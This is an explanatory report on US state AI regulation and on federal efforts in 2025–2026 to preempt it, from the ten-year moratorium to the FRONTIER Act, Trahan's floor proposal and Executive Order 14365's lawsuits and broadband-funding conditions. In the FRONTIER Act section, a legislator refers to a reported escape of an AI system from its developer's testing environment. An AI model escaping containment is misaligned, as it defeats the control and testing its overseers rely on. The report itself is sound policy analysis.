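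The most widely regulated use of AI is making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (October 2025) listed Wisconsin as the 38th state to pass a law on sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. California's AB 621 allows damages of up to $50,000 for distributing them, or $250,000 if the person acted with malice, according to PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules*. Most such laws punish whoever makes or shares the image. The ELVIS Act of 2024 in Tennessee, which Republicans control, also lets people sue a company that supplies a tool whose main purpose is to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission.

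States have less power to regulate deepfakes when their laws cover political speech or online platforms. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to remove some deceptive election deepfakes, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

New York's 2025 law on personalized pricing lets sellers use a shopper's personal data to set the price that shopper sees, but requires a notice next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A retailers' group argued that the notice was compelled speech, but a federal judge upheld the law. New York also became the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms, as MultiState reported, although some cities had already banned them.

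Texas passed the broadest AI law of any Republican-led state, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas or offers a product that Texans use. An early draft imposed duties similar to those in Colorado's AI Act, but the final law mostly bans developing or deploying AI with one of a short list of intents, such as to discriminate unlawfully, to encourage people to harm themselves or others, or to produce child sexual abuse material. Texas agencies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

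Intent is much harder to prove than effect. An employer may break the Illinois law by using a hiring tool that unintentionally rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Under TRAIGA, a difference in outcomes is not enough by itself to show intent. If a developer's carelessness led its chatbot to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, the developer would probably not be liable under TRAIGA because it lacked intent, though the family could still sue under ordinary injury law.

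Penalties under TRAIGA, Texas's AI law, can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix the problem before seeking penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. TRAIGA also overrides city rules on AI, so companies do not face different rules in each city.

### Bills and laws

People debating state AI laws often cite the number of bills. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, was following 1,109 AI-related bills from the 2025 sessions, and the figure usually quoted for 2026 is about 1,500 by March. These counts are of proposals, most of which never become law. They include bills to create study committees, fund AI lessons in schools and govern how state agencies use AI. The same proposal can be counted twice if each chamber has its own version, and some states carry unfinished bills over to the next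 year.

States enact far fewer AI bills than their legislators introduce. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, and many of those put no duty on AI companies. North Dakota made it illegal to stalk or harass someone with an AI-powered robot. Montana passed a "right to compute" law, which counts as an AI law even though it makes regulation harder by restricting the government's power to limit people's use of computers.

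The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, used a narrower definition, tracking 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found that about 20 had passed, roughly 2% of MultiState's total, though the two groups counted different things. Adding the laws of 2024 and 2026 and the many statutes on deepfakes would raise the number. There is no official tally, but the state AI laws that bind private developers or deployers probably number in the dozens or low hundreds, depending on how many deepfake laws one includes. Any one company has to comply with only some of them, since some apply only to frontier developers, for example, and others only to insurers reviewing claims.

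The counts also leave out laws that never mention AI, such as the Florida rules behind Megan Garcia's lawsuit.

### Duties that reach beyond the state

Companies can meet many of these duties in one state without changing what they do in others. A retailer can show New York's pricing notice only to shoppers in New York, and an insurer can send only Californian patients' claims to a doctor. An employer can notify applicants for jobs in Illinois without changing how it hires in Ohio. Chatbot time limits could work the same way, but the operator would have to know roughly where its users live and how old they are, which may mean collecting more data about all of them.

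When a state law requires developers to publish information, people in every state can read it immediately. California's SB 53 requires a developer to post its framework on its website, and the state's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Publishing a document costs the developer about the same no matter how many people read it.

The frontier laws probably affect more than paperwork. A developer has to follow its framework when it decides whether to release a model. It normally releases the same model everywhere, so if it delays a release to finish the tests it promised, users in all fifty states wait. But California does not directly dictate how anyone builds a model, because developers write their own frameworks. An Illinois audit could have a similar effect by pushing a developer to improve internal controls that it uses across the whole company.

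The Illinois hiring law can affect other states more indirectly. An employer can comply by dropping a biased tool in Illinois. If enough employers do so, the vendor may retrain the software, and it would probably sell the new version everywhere. TRAIGA applies to development itself, but it is aimed at people who intend harm, so it is unlikely to change many ordinary products.

The suicide protocol in California's SB 243 could change a chatbot only for Californians or for users in other states too, depending on how the operator complies. An operator can turn on a filter only for Californians, though it would be hard to explain to a family in another state why their child did not have it. If the filter is not enough and the operator retrains the model, teenagers in Florida will probably get the retrained version too.

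## Federal bills that would displace state AI laws

Congress could displace any of these state laws, provided it regulates companies rather than giving orders to states. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Republicans and a few Democrats proposed several ways to do this, and none became law. The proposals grew much narrower. The earliest would have suspended most state AI laws for ten years without replacing them, while the latest would let a state keep any law stricter than the federal one.

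### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states and localities, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score or recommendation for someone making a decision, so the ban would have applied to tools much simpler than a chatbot.

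States could still enforce criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to use, and laws that treated AI the same way as other technology. Megan Garcia's claims under Florida's ordinary rules on defective products would probably have survived. Illinois's rule that employers must disclose their use of AI to applicants would not have, because it applies only to AI.

Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need to end debate. Senators can remove a provision from a reconciliation bill if it has no real effect on federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a fund of about $42 billion for extending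 internet service. Any state that took the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Democrats argued that the wording also put states' existing BEAD grants at risk.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from AI copying. In late June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety, deceptive practices, and people's names, voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any law written for chatbots, because such a law burdens AI more than other products by design. Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal and sponsored an amendment to remove the provision entirely.

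The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the vote among the tech industry's main defeats on preemption. Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted for the amendment. Cruz voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, and Republicans tried again within five months.

This time, supporters of preemption looked to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to it by November 17, and Trump called for a federal standard the next day (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). On November 25, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general asked Congress to leave preemption out, arguing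 that states must be able to respond quickly as new harms appear. The next day, Representative Doris Matsui of California and other members of Congress objected in a letter to any "sweeping moratorium" on state and local enforcement (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

In early December 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republicans would look for another bill to attach the measure to, and Congress passed the defense bill without it. The next year's defense bill was still before Congress in early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a late-November review of the preemption fight, mentioned no attempt to use that bill and predicted that the question would move to the new Democratic House in January.

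### Whether Congress usually supplies a replacement

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins compared it with Congress's handling of earlier technologies, from airliners to genetically modified food. They found that Congress typically displaces state law only when it also supplies a federal rule, and that working out the federal rule often helps legislators decide which state powers to remove.

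In 1958, after several fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, Congress gave one federal agency control of the nation's airspace. In the late 1980s, food companies asked for a national nutrition label because many states were considering labels of their own. The George H. W. Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state officials feared weak federal rules. The administration accepted preemption after legislators wrote strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change. Carmakers had earlier opposed California's limits on exhaust emissions, but they too asked for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits.

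When Congress displaces a state law, the federal replacement can be much weaker. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month when President Obama signed a bill that barred state labels and set a far weaker federal standard. Congress had some reason to overrule Vermont, since experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. The industry was also worried about other states, since about half the states were considering similar labels.

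Congress has occasionally displaced state law without replacing it. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating fares as Congress was removing federal controls on them, and the 1998 moratorium on internet access taxes created no federal tax to replace them. But each of those laws covered one narrow subject. The 2025 moratorium was unusual because it set no federal rule and because it would have suspended most state rules on a technology that people use in hiring, medicine, housing and much else.

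Fu and Phillips-Robins also read the Supreme Court as allowing Congress to bar state laws only if a federal scheme regulates private conduct. That reading seems slightly too strict. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, the Court accepted the airline law because it gave airlines a right to set fares free of state control, and Congress could try to give AI companies a similar right. The lack of a federal replacement was therefore more a political weakness than a legal one.

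Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears many state rules more than it fears one federal rule. They think the best time to act is after conflicting state laws begin to multiply but before those laws become entrenched. When they wrote in September 2025, no state had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. By July 2026 three states had one, so the time for a federal law on those risks may have come, although the three laws conflict very little.

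### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the recommendations, states also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize developers for other people's illegal use of their models. They could still enforce generally applicable laws that protect children, including against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

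Under the recommendation on other people's misconduct, a state could prosecute a student who used an image generator to make a deepfake nude of a classmate, but it might be unable to fine the company that built the generator. Garcia's case is different because she blames the chatbot for her son's death, and no third party broke the law. However, Bloomberg Government described the framework as shielding developers from lawsuits, so a case like hers might also be at risk.

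The framework offered few new federal rules in exchange. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the White House told Congress not to create a new AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, praised the framework for showing the urgency of American leadership in AI. EPIC, a privacy group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" in a response quoted by Broadband Breakfast.

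Blackburn released her own draft in March. Like the White House, she wanted a national standard to replace differing state laws, but she proposed far more federal regulation in return. Her draft would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, add protections for children online, and give people rights over digital copies of their voices and likenesses. It would also let state attorneys general and private citizens sue developers, while the White House wanted to limit developers' liability.

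Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress at the time, but they had too few senators to end debate without Democrats. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) therefore argued that preemption would require a bipartisan deal. The most serious attempt at such a deal came from the House.

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had favored more oversight of AI. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she joined because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities announced in April 2026. In early June the two released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for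 comment before introducing a bill.

Obernolte agreed to federal rules that resemble the state laws on frontier models and are stricter in some ways. Large developers would undergo two outside audits a year, compared with one in Illinois, and the auditors would need a federal license. Fines could grow by up to $1 million a day, while the state laws cap them per violation.

The draft also gave federal officials the power to write detailed regulations, which Bullock considers its greatest advantage over the state laws. He notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices superficially. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such documents.

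In exchange, Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, her office said the ban would preempt laws including California's AB 2013 on training data and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. Her office described the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, but the draft made no such distinction.

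The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, which represents tech companies, generally supported the effort but thought the audits were too aggressive and feared they would expose trade secrets. Most of the other criticism concerned preemption. On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption provision, warning that a freeze would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported.

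Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". This is a fair description for catastrophic risks, where states could not have exceeded the federal rules. For some other subjects, the draft was closer to a moratorium. Bullock expects it would have displaced Texas's ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. The draft contained no child-safety rules of its own, though federal criminal law already prohibits the material itself.

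The ban would have most affected laws that states had not yet passed. Bullock thinks that as AI becomes more dangerous, states will adopt laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and that the draft would have blocked many of them until 2029. He considered its federal rules the best anyone had proposed but judged the draft harmful overall. The ban and the authority of the federal center that ran the audits would both have expired after three years, and Congress would then have had to negotiate them again.

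### Where development ends and use begins

Obernolte and Trahan intended states to keep their power over how people use AI. Whether states would have kept it depends on what counts as development. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a model as its weights. On a literal reading, a filter that checks a chatbot's messages before the user sees them is not part of the model, so a state could still require one.

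A court might not read the draft so literally. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI development. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", a phrase in the federal spam email law that covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice.

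He bases this on the Supreme Court's 2012 decision about California's slaughterhouse rules. California had also banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and it argued that a rule on sales was not a rule on slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed because the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the draft's ban on regulating development by forbidding companies to offer chatbots they had trained in a certain way.

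Suppose a state law requires that companion chatbots not discourage minors from telling anyone about suicidal thoughts. The law applies to the company that runs the chatbot and concerns only what the chatbot tells users. If a filter is enough, the company can comply without changing the model. If the company has to fine-tune the model, it can argue that the state is regulating development. The law's survival would depend on how well filters work, which could change from year to year. Bullock puts Idaho's chatbot law and many others in this uncertain group.

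Companies also keep changing their models after release. If a company fine-tunes its chatbot every month on recent conversations, each update happens after the chatbot was first deployed but before the new version is. The draft exempted "post-deployment activities", so a court would have to decide which deployment mattered. Customers may train models too. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own patients' records is using AI in the ordinary sense, but also doing something the draft listed as development.

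### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of revising the part of the draft on frontier models, Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The draft had relied on a general line between development and use. Section 9(b) of the bill would instead bar states and localities from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reports of safety incidents to the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the section targets.

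Savings clauses in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) protect the power of states and localities to adopt or enforce:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on how deployers and users use AI, as long as they impose no substantive duties on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release;
- laws that specifically protect minors from harms caused by the use of AI, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls;
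- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The clause on minors has no exception for developers' duties. A state could therefore require a company to retrain a chatbot to protect children, a requirement the June draft might have blocked. The savings clauses would give less protection to a similar rule for adults, but that rule would probably not be preempted anyway because it falls outside the three areas in section 9(b).

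Section 9(b) bars "new" obligations without defining the word. New York could argue that its law is not new because it passed before the federal act. But the act is probably better read as displacing existing frontier laws too, since it stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors wrote it with existing laws in mind.

The bill's ban on state incident-reporting rules is also broader than its other limits on state law. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, which limits which state disclosure and audit rules it displaces. But the ban on reporting rules covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum model size. A state might therefore be unable to require a report when someone steals a smaller model's weights, even though the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier models.

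The three areas don't include bans on releasing a model, the strictest kind of state law. An early version of New York's bill, which Fu and Phillips-Robins described, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. Such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report, so section 9(b) doesn't clearly cover it. A state might then still be able to forbid a release but not to ask developers about their safety tests. Courts could still find that a state ban conflicted with the federal scheme, much as the Supreme Court did with airbags in *Geier*. The federal bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that Congress wanted the Secretary to decide for the whole country.

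The bill's federal duties depend on a developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deployed a new frontier model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Once a developer reached $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organization would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This review would be more demanding than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks compliance.

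The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft for reaching too far, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In a statement also published there, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. The sponsors stressed both safety and uniformity in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the bill would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said companies should have to disclose incidents like that week's escape of an AI system from its developer's testing environment.

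Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would make preemption permanent by dropping the June draft's three-year limit. It also objected to letting developers make the first judgment about whether a risky model's benefits justify its release. A permanent ban on a few kinds of state law may restrict states less than a temporary ban on many kinds, but it would be harder to correct if the federal rules turned out to be weak, because Congress would have to pass another law to restore the states' powers.

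House leaders sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so unless it passes before January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Trahan's federal floor

On November 19, 2026, after Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by November 29.

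Deciding which law is more protective may be hard. Suppose the federal law required a yearly audit and an incident report within 15 days, the reporting deadline in the June draft. New York requires a report within 72 hours but no audit. If a court compared the laws one provision at a time, New York could keep its faster deadline and developers would also need the federal audit. If the court compared the laws as a whole, it would have to decide whether a faster report makes up for a missing audit. More disclosure isn't always more protective either, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker.

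A floor would largely satisfy Carson's objection to a federal ceiling, but it would remove much of the industry's reason for supporting a federal law. Developers would have to obey new federal rules in every state and might still face stricter ones in California or New York. Trump could veto a bill that sets only a floor if he insists on a single national standard. Trahan could also lose some of her original support, because Peters and Obernolte defended the July bill partly on the grounds that it would give developers one standard.

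### How three state rules would fare

This section compares the proposals by applying them to three kinds of state rules: those that require frontier developers to report safety incidents, those that protect minors who use chatbots, and those that require notice to people assessed by an algorithm. No court has interpreted the proposals, so some results are uncertain.

| Proposal | Incident report | Chatbot safeguard for minors | Notice about an algorithm |
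|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Suspended for ten years | Suspended, unless the law is criminal or treats AI like other technology | Suspended for ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Probably falls | Survives if it comes from a general child-protection law; otherwise unclear | Survives unless it unduly burdens lawful use |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Falls for three years, according to the sponsors | Survives if companies can comply without retraining | Survives for employers; duties on developers may fall |
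| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Falls | Survives | Survives |
| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Survives if more protective than the federal rule | Survives if the savings clauses remain | Survives if the savings clauses remain |

The June draft's effect on incident reports was less certain than its sponsors suggested. It defined development as ending at deployment, but many incidents happen later, when the public is using a model. California could have argued that reporting those incidents was a post-deployment activity. The FRONTIER Act removed this argument by explicitly naming incident reports.

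As the proposals became narrower, they preserved more of the state laws that protect minors. The 2025 compromise would have preserved these laws only if they placed no undue burden on AI, while the FRONTIER Act preserves them without that condition. Concern about child safety was one of the main reasons the earlier attempts met bipartisan opposition, so sponsors had a strong incentive to preserve them.

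An employer can tell an applicant without the developer's help that software ranked her application, but explaining why she ranked low may require information that only the developer has. Bullock expected the June draft to displace Colorado's SB 189, which relies largely on notices and replaced the state's broader act on algorithmic bias in May 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could still make the developer supply the explanation, because section 9(b) covers only disclosures about catastrophic risk.

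## Attempts to displace state AI laws without an act of Congress

Soon after Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the 2025 defense bill, President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, withhold money from them, and look for existing federal powers that could override those laws. The order could not displace any state law by itself because it only instructs the executive branch, as Bullock notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). A year later, most of the measures it called for were late, unfinished or untested in court.

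In the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that start-ups struggle to comply with fifty sets of rules, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. A draft leaked in November had criticized California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation, but the signed order named only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought the change made a federal attack on SB 53 slightly less likely.

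The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which became the White House framework of March 2026. It required that proposal to leave state child-safety laws in place, but it does not exempt those laws from lawsuits or funding conditions.

### The Justice Department's task force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on January 9, 2026. It filed no suits at first, partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify suitable laws beforehand, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

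Since then, the Justice Department has mainly supported companies that were already suing states. In April it moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado. In August it backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, while a federal judge considered whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

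Bullock had predicted that the Task Force would find few good targets. He reasoned that companies could already have sued over a costly state law that plainly conflicted with federal rules, and at the time he knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws. Federal support can still help a company by adding a second legal team and showing the judge that the government considers the case important.

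The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026, with a much broader role than suing states. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that it would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serve as the department's main link to the president's new Super Intelligence Force.

The order suggested two arguments to the Litigation Task Force. One is that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, but few federal regulations deal with AI. The other is that state AI laws interfere unconstitutionally with interstate commerce.

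### What the dormant Commerce Clause forbids

The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine is called "dormant" because it limits the states even when Congress has not used its power over interstate trade. Its main purpose is to stop states from protecting their own businesses against out-of-state competitors. Congress can lift the limit by passing a statute that permits what the state wants to do.

A court first asks whether a state law discriminates against out-of-state businesses in its wording, purpose or effect. If it does, the court almost always strikes it down, unless the state can show that the law serves a legitimate local purpose that no nondiscriminatory rule could achieve. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let local wineries ship directly to customers but restricted wineries in other states. An AI law would face the same problem if it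 put heavy obligations on out-of-state developers and exempted local ones.

The leading state AI laws do not discriminate against out-of-state companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies equally to developers inside and outside the state, and most of the companies it burdens are based in California.

Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike but incidentally affects interstate trade stands unless its burden on that trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state. The grower already used a packing plant just across the border in California and would have had to build another for about $200,000. Arizona's only interest was in having the fruit carry the state's name, to improve the reputation of its growers. The Court ruled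 for the grower.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws fail this test because they cost a lot and probably won't make residents much safer. Bullock replies that whether a safety law is worth its cost is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislatures. The Court noted in *Pike* that the law before it was not a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety regulation.

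### Pork and the reach of state law

Trump's complaint about laws that reach beyond state borders relies on a third argument, that a state may not control business conduct outside its borders even if it treats local and out-of-state companies alike. The Supreme Court greatly weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them but argued that it was almost automatically unconstitutional because its practical effect was to control farms outside California.

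All nine justices rejected this proposed rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, explained that the older cases the producers cited had involved discrimination. In some of them, states had required sellers to promise not to charge more locally than elsewhere, which took away the advantage of consumers or firms in other states. He also pointed out that many ordinary state laws affect conduct in other states, so a rule against all such effects would put a large part of state law at risk.

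The producers also lost under *Pike*, by 5 votes to 4, and the majority disagreed about why. Four of the five thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate trade. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but agreed with two of the others that judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral benefits such as the humane treatment of animals. The four dissenters would have let the *Pike* claim continue.

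Five justices were therefore willing to accept that the cost of changing production nationwide could be a substantial burden. This gives AI developers some hope, because a state rule on training could be an even heavier burden if, as Frazier argues, they cannot train a separate model for each state. But a developer would still have to persuade a court that the burden clearly outweighed the law's benefits, which would be difficult if the law was meant to save lives.

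The Court also left open a challenge to state laws that directly regulate sales with no connection to the state. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because the law reached sales made entirely outside Minnesota. An AI law could face the same challenge if it applied to developers with no users or business in the state. A law covering products offered to the state's residents would be much safer, even if a company responded by changing the product everywhere.

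### Broadband money and the list of "onerous" laws

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the review had to list laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. Being listed would not affect a law's validity, but the list was supposed to guide the Task Force's lawsuits and determine which states would lose federal money.

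The money comes from BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program that Senator Cruz had tried to use in the 2025 moratorium. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws cannot receive BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after states pay to build internet networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, expected about $21 billion to remain after it approved every state's construction plan, partly because the Trump administration had pushed down construction costs.

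NTIA repeatedly delayed its rules for the leftover money. It planned to release them in March, according to StateScoop, but in June its head, Arielle Roth, told Congress to expect them "this summer" (Roll Call, 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). On September 3, NTIA allowed states to spend some of the money on connecting more homes and businesses. It left other uses to later guidance, which would also have to specify which states could not receive money because of their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of September, states were still waiting, and several senators were pressing NTIA for an answer (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

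The power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said such conditions must be clear, must relate to the purpose of the spending, and must not coerce states or require them to violate the Constitution. In 2012 it held that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, often more than a tenth of the state's budget, if the state refused to expand the program.

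A federal agency can impose only the funding conditions that Congress has authorized. Under Cruz's plan, Congress itself would have set the condition, and it would have applied only to states that chose to take new money. The executive order instead puts a condition on money that Congress had already divided among the states under a formula. The administration argues that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI services that need fast connections. Bullock finds this implausible. A rule that requires a developer to publish its safety plans, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable.

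The Transportation Department had similarly required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island held that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. States could make some of the same arguments about BEAD, but the BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the general law on arbitrary agency action and lets courts overturn many of them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that these limits on review do not protect an agency that acts outside its powers altogether.

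Other grants could be at risk. The order directed every agency to consider denying discretionary grants to states with AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy, unless those states agreed not to enforce the laws while receiving the money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year in grants, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. The legal strength of such a condition would depend on how much choice Congress gave the agency in each program.

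California's experience with its internet laws shows how such an agreement might work. According to Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026), the state had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion BEAD construction grant whose terms would stop it from enforcing state internet regulations for 14 years. The state took the money but told the administration it still wanted to enforce its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic and universal phone service, according to Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026). Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reported that this did not change NTIA's position.

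Bullock quotes two conservative analysts who had argued that rich states such as California could turn down BEAD money and keep their technology laws, while small rural states could not. California's decision suggests that even a rich state may be reluctant to refuse more than a billion dollars. It may also prefer to take the money and dispute the terms later.

### When a federal agency can preempt

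The order also asked two independent regulators to look for ways to preempt state AI laws. A valid federal regulation can displace state law as fully as a statute can. In *Geier*, the airbag case, a Transportation Department rule blocked the driver's suit. But Congress had given that department power to set car-safety standards, and an agency without authority over a subject cannot preempt state laws on it.

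This is the main obstacle for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. The order directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, presumably including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The FCC had to begin within 90 days after the Commerce Department identified "onerous" laws, so any delay in that review also postponed the FCC's deadline. The FCC has not adopted such a standard.

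The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the FCC's chairman had earlier suggested using Section 253 of the Communications Act against state AI laws. That section overrides state and local laws that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. An AI model is not a telecommunications service, though customers may reach it through one. And a state law requiring a developer to report dangerous incidents does not prevent anyone from offering phone or internet connections.

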